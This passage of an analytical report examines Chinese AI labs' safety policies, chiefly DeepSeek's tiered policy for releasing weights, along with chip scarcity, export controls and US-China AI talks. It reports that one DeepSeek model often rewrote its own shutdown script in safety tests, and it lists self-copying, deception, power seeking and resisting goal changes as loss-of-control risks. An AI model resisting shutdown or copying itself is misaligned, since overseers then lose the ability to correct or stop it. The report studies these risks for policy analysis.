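Z.ai conducted security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3's weights in stages, according to Thorbecke. "Security" may translate *anquan*, which also means "safety", so the reviews could have covered accidents as well as attacks. A staged release lets a company cancel later stages if it notices problems. Because a company cannot recall open weights, staging their release is most useful if the early stages withhold something important or reach only a few users. Thorbecke does not describe the stages or any change Z.ai made because of the reviews, so the case shows at most that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights.

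Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and withheld the weights of a more powerful version. The public can still use that version if Alibaba sells access to it, though Alibaba can later withdraw it.

Alibaba's reason may still have been commercial. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that Alibaba had closed some earlier models for business reasons, not technical or political ones, though they said this in July, before the latest case. Even so, Alibaba had resumed publishing weights after closing the top version of Qwen 3.6, which would be less likely if the company were becoming steadily more worried about the danger of its models.

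### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek's document is a 12-page summary of an internal policy on "systemic risk". The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), written on the evening the document appeared, gives the fullest account.

The policy's definition of loss of control is close to the one in the EU's Code of Practice. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) quotes examples that include a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals. None of these examples is about dissent. Harmful manipulation is closer to the Party's usual worries, because it includes swaying large numbers of people.

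DeepSeek goes through five steps before a release.

1. It decides how people will get the model. A service on its website or through its API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model) needs one approval, and published weights need another.
2. It tests the model in each risk area. Testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, they repeat the tests with the service's guardrails switched off.
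3. It compares the model with two groups of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. The result puts the model in tier L1, L2 or L3, separately for each risk area.
4. In L2 and L3, it carries out a "red-line analysis" of how close the model comes to an unacceptable danger, using version 2.0 of the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.
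5. It decides whether to publish. In L2 and L3, an internal ethics committee has to approve the release of weights.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Apply strict safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval |
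| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Show a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

The tests without guardrails are the most useful because they use a model closer to the one people get when they download the weights. Those people can also retrain the model, so the worst case is worse than the one tested.

In L2, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after publication. Most of the safeguards it can use for an online service don't, which leaves mainly the choice of training data and the training itself. 程 also lists licence and acceptable-use terms among the protections for open weights. These terms are weak protection because DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026), which lets people use a model for almost anything.

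According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can instead pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities. These actions would count as restraint.

The committee that decides whether a risk is unacceptable has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy also keeps the teams that test models independent from those that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester. But the product team is represented on the committee, and outside experts don't have to be included.

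The committee also has a lot of discretion. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Two committees could therefore follow the policy and still reach opposite decisions about the same L3 model.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model in March 2027 and its testers score every model out of 100 in each risk area. The policy has no such scale, and these numbers are invented.

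| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 80 | 82 | L3 |

DeepSeek grades each area separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), and the new model's L3 grade for loss of control is enough to trigger the strictest conditions. The model averages about 62, well below the frontier's 76, so an overall ranking would put it in L2.

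DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website if it passed the separate assessment for that. To assess the weights, testers would switch off the guardrails. They might find that the model copies itself to another computer when it has the password but cannot steal one. The analysts would then judge whether that leaves enough distance from the red line. If the committee agreed that it did, DeepSeek would record the reasons and could publish the weights. Otherwise, it could withhold the weights, try to train the ability out of the model, or publish another version.

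Suppose that in June a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 85 on loss of control. DeepSeek's model, unchanged at 82, is now below the strongest open model, so it falls from L3 to L1 in that area.

The reasoning behind this is sensible up to a point. If people can already download something more dangerous, one more model may add little risk. According to 程, DeepSeek must record this added risk, along with severity, likelihood, uncertainty and the model's contribution to the cumulative risk. But if every developer used the same rule, each release would raise the level of risk at which the others had to be careful. The Shanghai framework's red lines stay the same when a rival releases a model, but DeepSeek requires an analysis against them only from L2 upwards.

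The tiers might not have held back any of DeepSeek's recent models. Based on Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro 0813 would apparently fall in L1 throughout, even though it often rewrote its own shutdown script.

According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. But the tiers depend mainly on ability, so the ordinary L1 assessment would have to catch a fairly weak model that resists being switched off. The published accounts don't specify what result would lead DeepSeek to fail a model in that assessment.

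### The missing document

On 4 December the news site 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed the policy document from its website. It compared screenshots of the company's transparency page from the two days and described the policy from copies that social media users had saved. It reported no explanation from DeepSeek.

There is no confirmation that the document has returned. In an article dated 6 December, ChinaTechNews described the policy as published and did not mention its removal or return.

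The summary described an internal policy, which DeepSeek's staff could still follow even if the public can't read it. But if the company later publishes an L3 model without a safety margin, critics will have to rely on saved copies of the summary, because DeepSeek no longer displays it. DeepSeek also promised in the policy to use each model card, the information sheet that comes with a release, to confirm that it had assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. Such a card with the next model would be good evidence that the policy is still in use.

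### Money, foreign customers and imitation

An obvious reason to keep a model closed is to sell access to it. Once a developer publishes its weights under a permissive licence, any cloud company can run the model and charge for it. Asia Society's Graylin found that chatbots and other text services earn little in China, where only video generation sells well, so the laboratories depend on foreign demand for growth. Keeping its top model closed lets Alibaba keep the income from selling access. It can also give away smaller models as advertising. TechNode listed a newly opened Alibaba model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in the same week as DeepSeek's policy.

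Revenue explains the other cases less well. Tencent and Moonshot made their models worse at something customers pay for. According to Graylin, DeepSeek has no conventional business model and owes its valuation to its brand as a national champion and the expectation of state support. Its open models are a large part of that brand. When the policy appeared, developers worried that DeepSeek might stop publishing weights, even though the policy opens by restating the company's commitment to open weights. If DeepSeek withheld an L3 model, it would lose some of the goodwill it gets from its open models, though it might earn more from its online service.

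A desire to satisfy foreign regulators and customers would explain DeepSeek's policy fairly well, since its terms and risk areas closely match the EU's, as do those of Concordia AI's assessment. A European bank might find a model easier to approve if it came with a risk assessment and a statement of reasons. However, ChinaTechNews expects that organisations under the EU's AI Act may still have to test the downloaded weights themselves before using them in high-risk applications.

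DeepSeek probably also imitated American companies, at least in the form of its policy, which resembles their frontier safety policies. 程 links DeepSeek's timing to announcements two days earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would slow down to work on alignment and the security of their weights. Two days is too little time to write 12 pages and set up a committee, and DeepSeek had already commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, which came out on 25 November. The American news could have affected when DeepSeek published the policy, but it could hardly have affected the decision to have one. DeepSeek also had to work out for itself how to treat open weights, because the leading American companies mostly keep their weights closed.

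Chinese rules probably explain one part of the policy. April's ethics-review measures require companies to have AI ethics committees, and DeepSeek gave its new body a matching name. Thorbecke also sees growing domestic pressure and notes that officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle. A company that expects such a law has a reason to write its own rules first, since regulators have borrowed from industry practice before. Of these cases, this one offers the best evidence that official policy affected a developer's safety procedures, but those procedures have not yet stopped a release.

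### Export limits that would look like caution

Beijing may want to restrict Chinese models for a reason other than safety. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and semiconductor technology. According to Asia Society, officials had earlier talked with large technology companies about foreign access to models, including unreleased ones.

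The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that same month that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. He suggested that the laboratories did not yet know about the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower than a general move to closed models. The first explanation is hard to believe for Alibaba and Z.ai, because Reuters had named both among the companies at the Commerce Ministry's talks. Both have since held something back, Alibaba by closing its top model and Z.ai by releasing a model in stages. These decisions could reflect government pressure, but each company also had ordinary reasons for its choice.

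An export limit would be hard to combine with open weights, because publishing a model's weights makes it available in every country. A limit on China's most capable models would also cover roughly the models that DeepSeek puts in L3. If DeepSeek withheld such a model next year, it could truthfully cite its safety policy while satisfying the Commerce Ministry.

But the two reasons should affect foreigners differently. Under DeepSeek's policy, a company in Brazil could still use the model through the API but couldn't download the weights. A rule meant to keep the technology from foreign rivals would probably restrict the API as well. It would also leave Chinese companies free to use the model, even if it behaved badly in shutdown tests.

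### Has anyone in China paused training?

OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 刘. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to allow more time for safeguards.

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have paused a training run for safety reasons. One could have done so without announcing it, since even a short pause might alarm investors. DeepSeek's policy calls for safety assessments during training as well as before release. But when the results are worse than expected, the remedies listed by the news site Guancha (观察者网) are to trace the cause and then adjust the data, training strategy or monitoring, and do not include stopping the run.

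## Is Chinese frontier AI limited by caution or by scarce chips?

Scarce chips limit Chinese frontier AI much more than caution does. Chinese laboratories that obtained more computing power have used it to train large models, and their leaders complain about chips far more than they warn of danger. But nobody knows how these laboratories would behave with plenty of chips, because they have been short of chips for as long as China's political leaders have talked about keeping AI under human control.

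A shortage of chips leads a laboratory to train smaller models and release them later, and so does fear of what a larger model might do, so either could explain China's lag of roughly six months behind the best American models. There is no useful earlier period of ample chips to compare with the present, because the United States has been tightening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the Politburo first responded to ChatGPT six months after the controls began.

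### How large the gap is

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI, but it has only an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite pictures, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and assumed that Huawei had filled them with the chips it was selling at the time. They estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

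China could in principle make up for smaller sites by building more of them. But the roughly 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, each about three quarters as powerful as an H100, would together supply only about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He wants to keep the export controls, but Epoch AI's estimate is not much more encouraging for China.

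The chips are also worse, by about two generations according to the practitioners who spoke to Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin. The gap appears to be wider for training models than for running them. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in a leaked meeting that his company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he thought equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users' questions. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips, because training needs more raw calculation and a continuous exchange of updates across the whole cluster.

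The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, a small fraction of what Colossus 2 has now. Electricity is not holding China back. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the American lead.

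### Training abroad

Chinese laboratories have got around the shortage mainly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Graylin found in July that frontier training still relied largely on these rented chips. Developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly for their speed and partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

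Moonshot depended on rented chips more than most Chinese AI companies. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got nearly all its access to Nvidia hardware through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital to training Kimi K3 in 2026. In November, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import, in Chinese models.

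Renting chips abroad was legal. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency had started mapping the practice after K3 drew attention to it. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule to stop it. According to Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

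The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so a Chinese customer can rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s at one site or across linked sites before the supplier needs a licence. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could in theory complete a training run the size of K3's in about five days. On 760 H100s, the same run would take more than two years.

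### What each explanation predicts

Scarcity and caution predict different behaviour on four occasions.

| Occasion | If chips are the limit | If caution is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive | The next training run grows | The run stays the same size, and some of the new chips go to testing |
| A finished model reaches a dangerous level of ability | The developer releases it on schedule | The developer delays, weakens or withholds it |
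| Training and safety tests compete for the same chips | Tests lose out | Tests keep their share, and training waits |
| Founders explain what holds them back | They name chips or money | They name a danger, and what would make them stop |

Chips and caution could limit the same laboratory at different times. For example, it might train the largest model its chips allow and then decide, out of caution, not to publish the weights.

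### What laboratories did with new chips

The largest new supply of chips offered to China never had its full effect. In January 2026 the Trump administration agreed to license exports of the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. TIME cites an estimate that China could get 890,000 of them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the maximum at one million, which would have given Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself that year.

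A fourfold increase would have been an excellent test, but Beijing blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Parekh. On 17 November Nvidia said it was stopping sales to China altogether. Beijing therefore accepted less computing power than it could have had, which hurt its own laboratories, but its evident motive was to build up Chinese chipmakers rather than to restrain AI. A government worried about runaway AI would have had no reason to push the same laboratories towards Huawei.

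Companies did receive smaller additions to their chip supply, and they used them to train large models. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it used more than 50,000 Chinese chips to train LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible, although the model performs below the leading systems. Moonshot's K3, which relied on rented Nvidia chips, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for its July 2025 predecessor, K2. This increase fits the explanation that scarce chips limit Chinese AI, but it is not a precise test because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much the company's chip supply grew between the two models.

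Companies also tried to get more chips while they still could. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that some had contacted overseas data centres about reserving capacity before the new rule. The Reuters story relies on three unnamed people, but prices also suggest that chips were scarce. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by early November. By then, Nvidia was requiring its overseas partners to keep a 51% share for non-Chinese customers. A buyer might want such a rack to serve customers rather than train models, so the price is better evidence of a general chip shortage than of a shortage for frontier training.

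Tencent's plans are harder to interpret. Its Hy4 model has around 700 billion parameters, and on 21 November, two days after the American rule took effect, the team behind it told Reddit users that the next model would be much larger (Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*). When asked how Tencent could catch up without enough advanced chips, the team said it was getting the most out of what it had. The team had published Hy4's system card the day before, so whatever the testers found did not deter Tencent from planning a larger model.

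The plan is evidence against caution being the limit, but it doesn't prove that chips are. If Tencent can expand the model while its access to foreign chips shrinks, its chip supply can't be an absolute limit. This is partly because the number of parameters is a poor measure of computing work. Most large Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each word they process. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and Cunningham calculates that training would have taken 33 times as much work if it had used them all. Tencent could double the total number of parameters and hardly change the amount of computing work needed for training.

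### Models that reach a danger threshold

Decisions about whether to publish a finished model's weights are easier to interpret, because publishing them requires almost no chips. A chip shortage even gives a developer a reason to publish, since other companies can then run the model on their own hardware.

In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee, which cites the report, adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's published weights for a few thousand dollars of computing power. The US government's standards institute rated the Z.ai model the most capable open model so far at cyberattacks.

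Z.ai has delayed releasing model weights for security reviews at least once, and Tencent and Moonshot have weakened their models' hacking skills. A lack of chips cannot explain those steps, so Chinese developers show some caution about misuse. But the public can still get models with hacking skills, and none of the steps concerned the size of a training run.

### Do chip controls leave too little for safety tests?

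The people who complained to Graylin that chip controls hurt safety testing also said that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. It is plausible that the controls hurt testing, because safety tests are easy to shorten when a laboratory has one good cluster and a rival is about to release a model.

But most safety tests do not need a good cluster. Testers run a finished model many times and examine what it does. This is the same kind of computing as answering customers' queries, which Chinese chips handle much better than training. Cunningham notes that separate copies of a model can do this work independently, and that chips from smaller Chinese makers can run evaluations even though laboratories cannot easily join them into one large training cluster.

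Safety testing would take only a small share of DeepSeek's computing capacity. Cunningham estimates that the company's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day with its larger V4 Pro model. If DeepSeek set aside 1% of that for safety, it would have 31 to 48 billion tokens a day. A very thorough test might put an agent through 100,000 tasks of 200,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in total, so DeepSeek could run the whole test every day within that 1%.

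Some safety research needs better chips, such as retraining a large model to see whether a safeguard holds. It also needs engineers, and those adapting software to Huawei's hardware are not available to study deception. Scarcity probably reduces this kind of research. But it is a poor excuse for not checking whether a model will let people switch it off, and it doesn't explain why laboratories published so few results from the tests they did run.

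### What founders say

Liang told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to TIME. Feith reports similar public statements by leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) described Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations that they would overtake American companies.

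These complaints are partly self-serving. Blaming Washington gives founders an excuse for investors when a model disappoints, and it repeats an argument that Beijing likes to make. But founders who held back out of caution would also have good reasons to say so, since Xi has called for human control and foreign customers like to hear about safety. Almost no founder has said this. Tang Jie of Z.ai came closest with his remark about recursive self-improvement, but he didn't say that worry about it was making his company train smaller models.

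Private comments from staff are also consistent with scarce chips being the limit. After the November rule, one researcher at a leading Chinese company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. That reaction would be odd if their employers had already been choosing to limit the size of their models.

Some Chinese start-ups say they prefer to increase training budgets cautiously, but their reason is financial: they say larger models bring diminishing returns. An unsigned commentary on longform.social suggests this may be a convenient belief for companies whose hardware can't economically run anything larger. That suspicion seems fair, though the start-ups could also be right about diminishing returns.

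### What a tenfold increase would show

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan for DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, ten times the number Liang mentioned to investors. The report is not well sourced, but the same arithmetic would apply to any company.

Cunningham estimates that a run the size of K3's, roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, would take 50,000 of these chips about 49 days. At that rate, if DeepSeek trained on all 50,000 chips for 90 days, it could complete a run about 1.8 times as large, or roughly 4.4 × 10²⁵ calculations.

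| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| Chip-days in 90 days | 1.44 million | 14.4 million |
| Largest possible run (calculations) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, because researchers also test designs, train small versions and refine the result. But if that share stays the same, a tenfold increase in total computing still makes the final run ten times larger.

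If DeepSeek's next training run did grow tenfold, then the company had wanted a larger run all along and lacked the chips for it. Any caution it has did not prevent a run of that size, though it might prevent a larger one.

Results in between are more likely, and they can be expressed as the logarithm of the growth in the training run divided by the logarithm of the growth in computing power. If both grow tenfold, the ratio is 1. If computing power grows tenfold but the run grows only threefold, the ratio is about 0.5, and if the run doesn't grow at all, it is zero. The growth in computing power has to include everything the company can use. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, and if those were worth another 16,000 Ascends, an increase from 16,000 to 160,000 Ascends would raise its total from 32,000 to 176,000, or 5.5 times. A run that grew 5.5 times would then have a ratio of 1.

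A flat run would be consistent with caution, but also with several duller explanations.

| Other reason for a flat run | What would help to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The chips came late or kept failing | Signs that the cluster is working at full capacity |
| The chips went to customers | Use of the company's models that grew much more slowly than its supply of chips |
| The company spent more on experiments or later stages of training | Total computing power for research, not only the final run |
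| Better methods made a larger run unnecessary | A new model that is no better than the old one |
| Money or training data ran short | Recent fundraising, and continued access to good data |
| The state told the company to favour applications | Rivals with different owners that did not also stop growing |

The second of these could easily absorb most of the new chips. Cunningham estimates that demand for DeepSeek's models is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and thinks 16,000 chips could serve 11 to 17 trillion if most customers used the smaller V4 Flash. If demand also rose tenfold, serving customers would take between a fifth and nine tenths of the enlarged fleet.

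Better methods are also a serious possibility. DeepSeek's July version of V4 Flash was the same size as the April preview, yet it beat the preview of the larger V4 Pro on several tests because of further training after the main run. An outsider who looked only at model size would have missed this improvement.

Data may become a tighter limit than chips for some companies. Chinese laboratories have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, which American companies have been blocking more aggressively since September. According to Parekh, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that losing this source completely could widen the gap with the best American models from 3–6 months to nine months. Money is also a limit, despite Liang's remark. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well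 as chips, and that even Alibaba planned to invest only $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's priorities, together with the industry's constraints, have pushed developers towards goals other than building the most capable model.

Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek would remove some of these doubts. Moonshot is about to lose most of its foreign chips and has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia, while DeepSeek expects more chips from Huawei. If chips are the limit, Moonshot's next large training run should be smaller or later than planned, and DeepSeek's should grow. If both companies are holding back out of caution, the change in supply should make little difference to either.

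### Is the scarcity partly a choice?

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips in total to match the largest American training runs, which at the time used about 100,000 chips. On this view, China's problem is partly that it spreads its chips among many companies and cities, and a government set on having the most powerful model could bring them together. Beijing has not done so, which might suggest that it doesn't want such a model badly or is wary of it.

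The argument has weakened since CSIS made it, because Colossus 2 alone now has the capacity of more than a million H100s. Pooling chips would also be hard. Cunningham points out that Chinese chipmakers use different software and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are rivals and would not readily lend each other their best hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without better information about who rents it, so a hidden state cluster can't be ruled out. Still, ordinary commercial and technical obstacles explain why the chips are scattered, and no official has given safety as a reason.

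### How scarcity changes the price of caution

The chip shortage makes DeepSeek's December policy easier to follow. The policy's strictest conditions apply only to models at or beyond the frontier, which DeepSeek is less likely to have while chips are scarce, so the company could comply for years without giving anything up. Beijing can likewise call for human control without giving up much while American export rules do much to slow Chinese development.

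Chip scarcity can also make companies less careful. A laboratory that has to leave its rented data centre by mid-February has a strong incentive to finish training first and postpone tests that might reveal problems. Fear of falling further behind adds to this pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the shortage will get worse as demand grows.

A shortage of chips might also hide real caution. If a Chinese founder has privately decided not to train beyond a certain point, but his chips run out well before it, he will behave exactly like a founder who has set no limit. OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratories known to have postponed training for safety, have far more chips than any Chinese company. This may be relevant, although they also differ from Chinese companies in many other ways.

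More chips would test whether caution or scarcity limits Chinese laboratories, but the supply depends largely on Washington. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a deal with Beijing and strict enforcement of US export controls, but rates an outcome between the two as more likely. Chinese laboratories would then probably remain short of the best chips and have few chances to show caution by turning them down.

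## How did Beijing respond to proposals to slow frontier AI?

Beijing rejected the best-known proposal to slow frontier AI within two days of its publication in September 2026. That month it also agreed with Washington to hold talks on AI's risks and open a channel for AI incidents. Because the Trump administration also refused to slow down, China's leaders never had to respond to an offer from another government, and rejecting the proposal had few consequences for them.

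### The talks that came first

The American and Chinese governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after the American administration changed, mainly, according to Asia Society, because they were staffed by diplomats and White House generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them.

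Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. He reportedly wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, a concern about misuse (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

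*People's Daily* welcomed the talks on 1 June, though Trivium China's headline, *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), suggests the welcome was qualified. Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He warned that, without an agreed slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet in six to 12 months, and said that pacing would need China's cooperation (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

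The essay also contained much that no Chinese official could accept. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*).

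Slowing frontier development would by itself favour whoever is behind, because a follower can catch up while the leader waits. The chip controls Amodei proposes would remove that advantage. Some analysts already regard the existing controls as a kind of slowdown that the United States imposes on China alone.

The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay in an editorial the next day, and Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He added that all parties should work together on AI.

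That same Monday, TC260 published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which includes a warning that AI might outrun human control. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said there was more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government "than people might assume". They do seem to agree about the danger itself. Beijing objected mostly to who was proposing the slowdown and who would benefit from it, although the word "fearmongering" suggests that the ministry also thought Amodei was exaggerating.

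Amodei made a more modest proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). He suggested that governments could begin with agreements every country would accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then work out how to verify each other's promises, and finally build a global alert system. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September dialogue. Neither government's account of what they agreed mentions pacing.

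### What each side said it had agreed

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | No formal statement; Bessent spoke of "AI protocols" |
| Washington, September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" |
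| Shenzhen, November | The two countries should "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep it "always under human control" | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent of limits on military AI |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Beijing kept saying AI. The two governments' September texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, are otherwise almost identical. In the American text, "super intelligence" is only Trump's new name for AI in general, though it is easy to misread as announcing talks about superintelligence in the usual sense.

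The AI item agreed in September, listed seventh in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention human control. Xi did use the phrase in his own remarks at the White House. The Chinese readout in November also included it, while Trump told reporters about guardrails without giving details. The phrase is therefore better evidence of Xi's preferred language than of anything Washington has accepted.

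Bessent's account of Shenzhen is more specific, but two reports of it differ on how much autonomy it rules out. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which could permit autonomy in minor ones. Both versions go beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither would affect what a laboratory may train. The line that Thorbecke quotes from the Chinese readout doesn't mention the military.

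### Has the dialogue met?

The two countries have held the dialogue at least once, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of the Washington summit. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva. The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

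It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Thorbecke writes that AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, but only the brief statements above followed in public. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

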